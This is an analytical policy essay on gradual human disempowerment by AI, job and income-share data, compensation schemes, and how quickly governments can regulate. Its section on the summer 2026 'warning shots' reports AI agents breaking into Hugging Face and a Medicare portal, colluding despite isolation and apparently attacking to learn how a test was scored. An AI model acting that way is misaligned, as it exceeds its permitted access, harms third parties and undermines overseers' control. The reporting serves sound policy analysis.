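In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose influence even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

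People have money to spend mainly because employers need their labour. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, so companies mostly produce what households want. If AI replaces workers, their income will go to whoever owns the AI, and companies will produce for those owners instead. Households might still be richer than today while losing most of their say over what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy. This could happen even if no company wants it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to a faster rival, and people will stop learning skills they expect AI to take over.

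Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has historically given them a reason to educate people and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. The same might happen to a government funded by taxes on AI companies. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, whereas automated forces might not. In Leipzig in October 1989, some 70,000 people marched against the East German government and the security forces did not shoot.

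Culture has also depended on people, because an idea that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with that community. AI systems that write, recommend content and keep people company could spread an idea regardless of how it affects its audience.

Repairing one of these ties can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves part of the economic problem, but citizens then rely for their income on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

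### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people would still own the capital. AI systems don't own property by default, so the income would go to human shareholders. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. It is therefore more likely that a small number of owners, executives and officials would end up with most of the power. The essay rates a future in which aligned AI still leaves everyone powerless as about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

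This is a good objection to the broadest version of the argument, but it offers little comfort to most people. Someone with no job and no shares has lost their economic influence whether a billionaire or an AI system gained it. Capital may not protect its owners for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

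The essay also suggests waiting, because if the problem develops gradually, people will have time to understand it and better AI to help solve it. But in the meantime people may lose their means of responding, such as strikes, which work only while employers need the strikers.

Both sides assume that AI will keep advancing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that this progress will be uninterrupted. If AI stalled for twenty years at a level where it still needed supervision, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

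### What has happened to jobs so far

American employers still need workers, but they are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to track 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no such gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

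The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

But other evidence makes the cause uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation halved this gap to 9 points. Employment in some of the occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.

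Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar drop in public data, of about 16% relative to older workers and less exposed industries. The same calculation gives drops of about 15% and 18% after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, before generative AI existed. In those recessions, though, older workers in exposed industries also lost ground, which apparently has not happened this time.

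The Nordic countries keep better records, and the effects there look smaller. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They could rule out an average effect of more than 2% on either two years after ChatGPT appeared. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. A US study summarised in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), by contrast, found that junior hiring slowed at firms that adopted AI. In *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, Kostøl (2026) found a negligible difference in Norway, where employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed between October 2022 and February 2026.

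The Danish records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do a day's work by themselves, so they provide little evidence about the models of late 2026. The American payroll data are more recent, and the gap they show is still widening. AI probably explains part of that gap, but nobody has shown how much.

Layoffs are a smaller problem so far. Goldman Sachs attributes 208,000 layoffs to AI, or about 5,000 a month, while employers nationwide normally lay off well over a million people a month. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that data centres have added some 319,000 construction jobs relative to the usual trend, though these end when the buildings are finished. According to the same article, Goldman expects firms to keep hiring little and firing little for another year.

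Productivity figures show no sign that AI is replacing workers quickly either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. If companies were producing the same output with far fewer people, growth should have risen sharply. Many workers do save time. At the Danish workplaces that did most to promote chatbots, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day, but most Danish users spent the time they saved on other tasks.

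### Labour's shrinking share of income

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This year will probably be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Their share fell because profits grew faster than pay, so pay itself hasn't necessarily fallen. Each percentage point of a $33 trillion economy is $330 billion a year, or about $2,000 per worker.

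Most of the decline in U.S. workers' share of income came before generative AI. A separate official measure is also at a record low of 52.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts that measure at 63.9% in early 2000, so it has fallen about 11 points. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so roughly 7 to 10 of those points were lost before ChatGPT. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, quoted in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), dates the start of the fall to 2001. Economists blame offshoring, weaker unions, dominant companies and earlier automation, among other things.

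AI may have contributed to the last few percentage points of the fall in labour's share of national income, but possibly without replacing anyone. When a chip company's profits rise sharply, labour's share falls even if every worker keeps their job.

### Helping people who lose work

Retraining programmes pay for people to learn a different occupation, and their record is mixed. In 2017 the research firm Mathematica completed a large randomised evaluation of the main US programmes, and found that access to funded training did not raise earnings over the following 30 months. Programmes that select applicants carefully and train them for particular local employers do much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of these in 2022 and found that the programmes raised earnings by more than a tenth, and in some cases by about a third. But retraining helps only if AI doesn't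 take over the new occupation as well.

Wage insurance covers part of the loss when someone has to take a worse-paid job. If a worker goes from $60,000 a year to $45,000, a scheme that pays half the difference gives them $7,500 a year, usually for about two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied an American scheme for people who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, comparing workers just above and just below the minimum age of 50. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the extra tax revenue covered the cost. A Canadian trial in the 1990s found only small effects. Wage insurance would suit displaced workers aged 35 and over, the group Goldman is most worried about. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that these workers suffer most and that finding a new job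 takes about five weeks longer.

It does nothing for graduates who can't find a first job, and the evidence of harm is strongest for this group. Subsidies for apprenticeships and first jobs would fit this problem better, though I know of no trial of them in occupations exposed to AI.

Income support gives people money whether or not they find work. In the largest recent American trial, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 who got $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others. This suggests that a modest income doesn't make people stop working, but no trial of this size can show what would happen if everyone received the money, or who would pay for it.

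### Who would pay?

Lichtenberg reports Goldman's forecast that AI could displace one in 11 workers. Suppose, much more pessimistically than Goldman, that all of these workers, about 15 million Americans, never worked again, and that their employers kept the savings as profit, about $1.5 trillion a year at today's pay. Suppose also that the government taxes pay at 25% and profits at 15%, and gives each displaced worker $30,000 a year.

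| Item | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Tax lost on pay (25% of $1.5 trillion) | $375 billion |
| Tax gained on profits (15% of $1.5 trillion) | $225 billion |
| Net loss of revenue | $150 billion |
| Support for 15 million people | $450 billion |
| New revenue needed | $600 billion |

To raise all of this from the additional profits, the government would have to tax them at 55% instead of 15%. Raising it from all corporate profits would take about 9 extra percentage points. By Crosby's figures, those profits are about $4.9 trillion a year before the additional $1.5 trillion. That is a big tax increase but not an impossible one, and faster growth would make it easier. The cost also depends heavily on how long people are out of work. If AI displaced the same 15 million people evenly over ten years and each found a similar job after a year, only 1.5 million would need support at any time, at $45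 billion a year.

A tax on computing power would be easier to collect, because data centres are large and hard to hide. But yearly US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, and a 10% tax on that increase would raise only about $70 billion. Companies could also avoid the tax by building abroad. It would slow AI development somewhat, which supporters of pacing would consider an advantage. A profits tax raises more, but multinational companies are good at reporting their profits in countries with low taxes.

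Public ownership gives people a direct share of the profits. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time. A government could build up a similar fund of shares in AI companies. Its payments would rise with the companies' value, so they would be largest in the future where people need them most. If the fund held 10% of companies worth $10 trillion and paid out 4% a year, each American would get only about $120. If the companies became ten times as valuable, each would get about $1,200.

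Alaska's experience also supports Kulveit and colleagues' warning about depending on the state. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. Shares that people own themselves would be harder to take away, though some people would sell them early.

Competition policy could stop the profits from becoming so concentrated in the first place. Regulators can block mergers, forbid cloud companies from demanding exclusive deals with AI developers, and require suppliers to let customers take their data elsewhere. Prices then fall and customers keep more of the gains. But in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, splitting the same resources among more developers makes the race to AGI more dangerous. Regulators could avoid much of this problem by focusing on the companies that sell and apply AI, where more competition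 adds little to the race.

### Limits on the people who control AI

Mass surveillance used to require many people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, as well as informers, to watch 16 million people. AI could read everyone's messages for much less money, so the law has to limit surveillance as its cost once did. Legislators could require a judge's approval before an agency uses AI to search private data, including data it has bought from companies. They could also ban automated systems from using force against people unless a named officer has made the decision. The EU AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes, but it doesn't apply to military or national security uses.

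People also need to know who directs the most widely used systems. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the model's standing instructions and began publishing them. Users noticed because the change was clumsy, but a subtler one that favoured a candidate or a company's owner might have gone unnoticed for months. Developers could publish all such instructions and require several people to approve each change. Auditors would still have to check whether a developer had trained the model itself to favour particular people or groups, because the published instructions would not reveal that. For models that only the government uses, a legislative committee could inspect the instructions and the records of use.

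Keeping people involved in important decisions protects individuals as well as democracy. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme calculated welfare debts automatically, with much less human checking than before, and unlawfully claimed money from about 433,000 people. But requiring a human signature is not enough, because an official who has to approve 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each and will mostly agree with the computer. To test this checking, agencies could include cases with known errors and count how many the officials catch.

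Careful human review costs money, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and states to increasingly evade rules that require it as the cost of obeying them rises. They think limits on AI's role will mostly delay the loss of human influence. They also want governments to track measures such as AI systems' share of the economy and the number of major corporate decisions these systems make. This tracking would be cheap and would help settle whether human influence is shrinking.

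### What gets harder with delay

Some of these measures will be much harder to adopt once governments and companies depend on AI.

| Measure | What makes it harder later |
|---|---|
| Limits on AI surveillance and force | Leaders would have to give up tools they already use |
| Public ownership of shares | The shares cost more once profits have grown |
| Higher taxes on AI profits | AI companies have more money for lobbying |
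| Rules that help customers switch suppliers | Customers have built their work around one system |
| Trained staff who can work without AI | Experienced people retire and nobody has learned from them |

Support for workers can wait longer, because unemployment is easy to see and people who lose their jobs can still vote. Legislators could also pass a law now that raises benefits automatically if employment falls below a certain level. In March 2020, within weeks of the first lockdowns, the US Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. By contrast, Congress did not vote until 2015 to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records that the government began after the attacks of September 2001.

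## Can governments act quickly enough?

Unemployed Americans got the extra $600 a week quickly in 2020 because every state already had an office that paid unemployment benefits. The US has no office with comparable powers over dangerous AI models. After a disaster, Congress would have to pass a law, and the government would then have to find people able to enforce it.

### From a problem to a working rule

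Somebody first has to notice a problem and convince legislators that it matters. The legislators draft a bill and look for votes. If it passes, an agency writes the detailed rules, hires people who understand them and starts checking whether companies comply. A rule has its full effect only when companies expect to be caught breaking it.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the negotiations, which is partly why the Act treats such models separately. California took just under two years to get from its first frontier AI bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, to SB 53 taking effect. Congress may well be slower, since it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023 (Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality*, 2026).

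The durations in this table are invented, but none of them is unusual.

| Stage | Starting from nothing | With information, staff and legal authority ready |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and understanding the problem | 4 months | 1 month |
| Drafting and passing a law | 14 months | None |
| Writing detailed rules | 6 months | 3 months |
| Hiring and training staff | 6 months | None |
| Inspecting companies and enforcing the rules | 6 months | 2 months |
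| Total | 36 months | 6 months |

Some stages can overlap, which would shorten the first total. A failed vote or a lawsuit could easily add a year to it.

### How far AI advances in the meantime

Most of the SAFE Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time (2 to the power of 4.5).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as how long a human expert takes on tasks that the agent would complete half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and an agent usually finishes them much faster than the expert. METR (2026) originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. With a larger set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell to 131 days.

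| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (assumed) | 2.8-fold | 23-fold | 512-fold |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 2.6-fold | 18-fold | About 330-fold |
| 7 months (METR, 2019 to 2025) | 1.8-fold | 6-fold | 35-fold |

The 18-fold figure is the best current replacement for 23. It is fairly robust. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% change in either direction would give growth of between 14-fold and 25-fold. The horizons are much less certain, and the last column deserves little weight because it assumes that the trend holds for three more years.

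METR updated its measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the update's title that the abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure", which is a problem for any law that depends on measuring them.

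Progress on real work may also be slower than forecasts suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. The forecast length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times Google's figure. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is a strong reason not to tell legislators that AI will soon do 18 times as much of everyone's job. The comparison is less reassuring about hacking, because models improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as whether a break-in worked.

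### Preparing before anyone knows which rules are needed

Winter and Bullock propose a way to shorten the delay without guessing what AI will be able to do. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now, while acquiring the information, staff and legal authority to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They call this "radical optionality", radical because of the expense they would accept. They argue that if AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, governments should spend almost any amount on being ready, even on measures with a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

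Winter and Bullock would first have the government collect more information about AI. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. Winter and Bullock would also protect any employee who warns the government of a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to manage catastrophic risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might not be protected.

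Legal authority has to remain effective as the technology changes. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model whose base model's final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing a number in a statute takes a new bill, so Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition itself, supervised by elected politicians. They also favor rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs, such as a model passing a particular test of hacking ability.

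Staff take governments the longest to acquire, because AI companies can pay many times a government salary. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. It would be cheap, but many members would probably work for the companies involved in the emergency.

Their proposals make sense under almost any view of AI, including Koonin's, but the argument for going no further is weaker. Winter and Bullock treat money as almost irrelevant beside the stakes, yet they reject measures that would noticeably slow innovation. If the stakes are that high, a year's delay to new products may matter little too. They reply that authoritarian states would carry on anyway, and that powerful AI could itself prevent disasters. Preparation alone also doesn't deal with a model that is already dangerous, and even an excellent agency could act too late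 if it waits for certainty.

### What the British and American institutes can do

The UK AI Security Institute, which the government set up in November 2023, is the best-prepared body of this kind. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It tests frontier models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in them, and other countries' institutes use its testing software, Inspect. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

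But the institute can't make a company hand over a model. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The institute regained access after 17 days, but AI is moving fast enough that some models could be released to the public in that time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should rely less on early access and also help set standards for private testing firms. This would make it more useful in Britain, although those firms would need access to models too.

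The US centre, CAISI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. The extra British money equals about 16 years of the American budget. CAISI has still done useful work, including tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models.

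The leadership of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has been unstable. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the centre's parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre then stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

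Being closer to the president might bring the centre money and attention. Critics told the Associated Press that it might also lead officials to soften findings that embarrass the industry. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this because the centre no longer publishes.

### Reporting incidents and stopping a model

A good reporting system would work in two steps. Within a day or so of a failure, the company would briefly tell officials which system had failed, whom it had affected and whether the problem was continuing. Officials would use this alert to warn the victims and other developers. The company could send a full explanation weeks later.

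Reports of near misses are the most useful because they arrive before the damage, but companies have little reason to volunteer them. American pilots have sent NASA confidential reports of their own mistakes since 1976, and in return they usually escape a penalty for unintentional violations. A similar bargain could work for AI if it protected only companies that promptly reported near misses, and not those that had injured people or hidden the problem for months.

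Officials have to decide in advance what evidence would justify an emergency order to shut down an AI model, and companies have to know how to comply without cutting off a hospital that depends on the model. Two of the bills before Congress in 2026 would give a US department the power to issue such orders, but neither could reach copies of an open-weight model.

Winter and Bullock deliberately leave emergency powers out of their plan because they think the Department of War misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime when it punished Anthropic over a contract negotiation. This is a serious objection, since a president who can shut down a dangerous model can also use that power against a company that has annoyed him. But leaving out emergency powers doesn't prevent abuse, because officials can stretch the powers they already have. A narrow power that expires after a few weeks,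 with a judge reviewing each use, would probably be safer than leaving them to do that.

### Did the summer's warning shots produce action?

A warning shot is a serious but limited incident that shows a larger danger is real. OpenAI used the term for a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

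A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A rule requiring companies to report such cases within days could therefore have alerted officials before the attack on Hugging Face.

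The responses varied a lot in how much they owed to these incidents.

| Month in 2026 | Official action | What the incidents contributed |
|---|---|---|
| July | Work on the FRONTIER bill continued in the House | Little, since its sponsors had released a draft in June |
| August | The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models | Nothing, since a law of 2024 had set the date |
| August | The White House and AI companies worked out the details of voluntary testing | Probably some urgency, but the order dated from June |
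| September | Six companies signed the White House accord | A great deal |
| September | The US and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents | Probably something |
| October | Britain gave its institute £120 million more | Probably a good deal |
| November | California sued OpenAI, and Australia planned tougher rules | Everything in California's case, and most of it in Australia's |
| December | Three strong bills were before Congress, none of them law | Support for stricter powers, though work on federal rules began earlier |

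The accord followed what the Associated Press called alarming reports of AI systems evading their makers' control. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* also links Britain's decision to pressure from the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. But Britain was already strengthening its institute. On 23 September the government appointed Jade Leung, who also advises its AI Taskforce on security, vice-chair of the institute (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

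Some of the American work was also under way before July. On 25 June, a House committee approved a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April had already helped bring together the two sponsors of the main House bill. A company's description of what its model could do may therefore have influenced Congress about as much as an actual break-in.

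The incidents did not persuade the leaders who control Congress's agenda to regulate AI. In mid-September, two months after the attack, House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could "self-police" and ruled out a moratorium, arguing that the US would lose its lead over China. Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Republican senators had barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that week. Two weeks later Trump hosted the signing of the accord. The incidents had made some response politically necessary, and the government chose one that needed no legislation and carried no penalties.

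### Could a larger crisis open the way?

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the London think tank Chatham House in March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that binding international rules are close to impossible at present. The US has no reason to let other countries constrain its companies, and China won't let outsiders examine its models. In their view, this may change only when the consequences of doing nothing become too serious. A crisis forces leaders to decide quickly and makes it harder for any one of them to block an agreement.

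What governments can agree on depends on the institutions and guidelines that already exist. Wilkinson and colleagues give the Chernobyl nuclear disaster as one example. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by late September governments had adopted a convention that requires countries to report such accidents promptly. The negotiators could start from guidelines on reporting accidents that an existing international agency had published the year before. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments similarly turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board. The Basel III rules for banks took much longer, and some countries were still phasing in the last parts more than 15 years after the crisis.

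Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to draft treaty texts now, in separate parts that they could adopt as needed, with agreed limits on what AI may do. They also want AI safety institutes to have a formal role in a crisis and the money to perform it, and officials and experts in rival countries to know whom to call. By this standard, the US was badly prepared in the summer of 2026, because the official who ran its testing centre resigned in the same month as the attack.

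Wilkinson and colleagues concede that crises have not reliably produced good rules. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 is a well-known bad one. Parliament passed it within months of several savage attacks and banned certain types of dog, largely based on appearance, but hospital admissions for dog bites have risen greatly since. A law written in the week after an AI break-in might similarly ban agents from searching for software flaws, which would hurt defenders more than criminals. Drafting rules in advance reduces this danger, but only if the crisis resembles one the drafters anticipated.

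The argument also assumes that a limited crisis comes before a catastrophe from which society can't recover. Suppose each year brings a 30% chance of a limited crisis large enough to produce strong rules, and a 3% chance of the catastrophe. The catastrophe would then come first about 9% of the time. If the rules took three years to work after the limited crisis, the chance of a catastrophe before they worked would be about 17%. If governments had prepared and needed only six months, it would be about 10.5%.

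Preparation would remove most of the risk that comes from delay, even if the rules ended the danger only once they were in force. It would not reduce the original 9%, which only measures that governments adopt without waiting for a crisis can reduce. That share would be larger if AI systems became better at hiding misbehaviour, because small failures would then be less likely to be discovered.

### Voters, money and votes in Congress

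Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans already wanted rules for AI safety, even if the rules slowed development. But politicians change their votes in response to public opinion only if ignoring it might hurt them, and many people who want AI regulated probably care more about prices or healthcare when they choose a candidate.

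AI mattered in the midterm elections of 3 November, most visibly in the local votes against data centres. But those voters were opposing specific buildings, and a candidate for Congress could agree with them without taking a position on testing frontier models.

The AI industry has spent heavily on politics, and much more of the money has gone to supporting light regulation than stronger safeguards. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

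Congress has hardly voted on AI, so it is hard to show that any of this has changed votes there. The clearest case is from July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Public opinion may have helped, along with strong objections from state officials in both parties. But the vote came a year before the attack on Hugging Face and a month before Leading the Future announced itself, so we can't use it to judge the effect of either. In September 2026 no AI safety bill had enough support to reach the floor of either chamber.

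Legislators' proposals have changed more than their votes. The clearest example is their retreat, between June and December, from overriding state laws. Public pressure, the summer's incidents and complaints from state legislators probably all contributed. The effect of political spending is harder to see, because spending can keep a bill from reaching a vote.

The members of Congress elected in November take their seats in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
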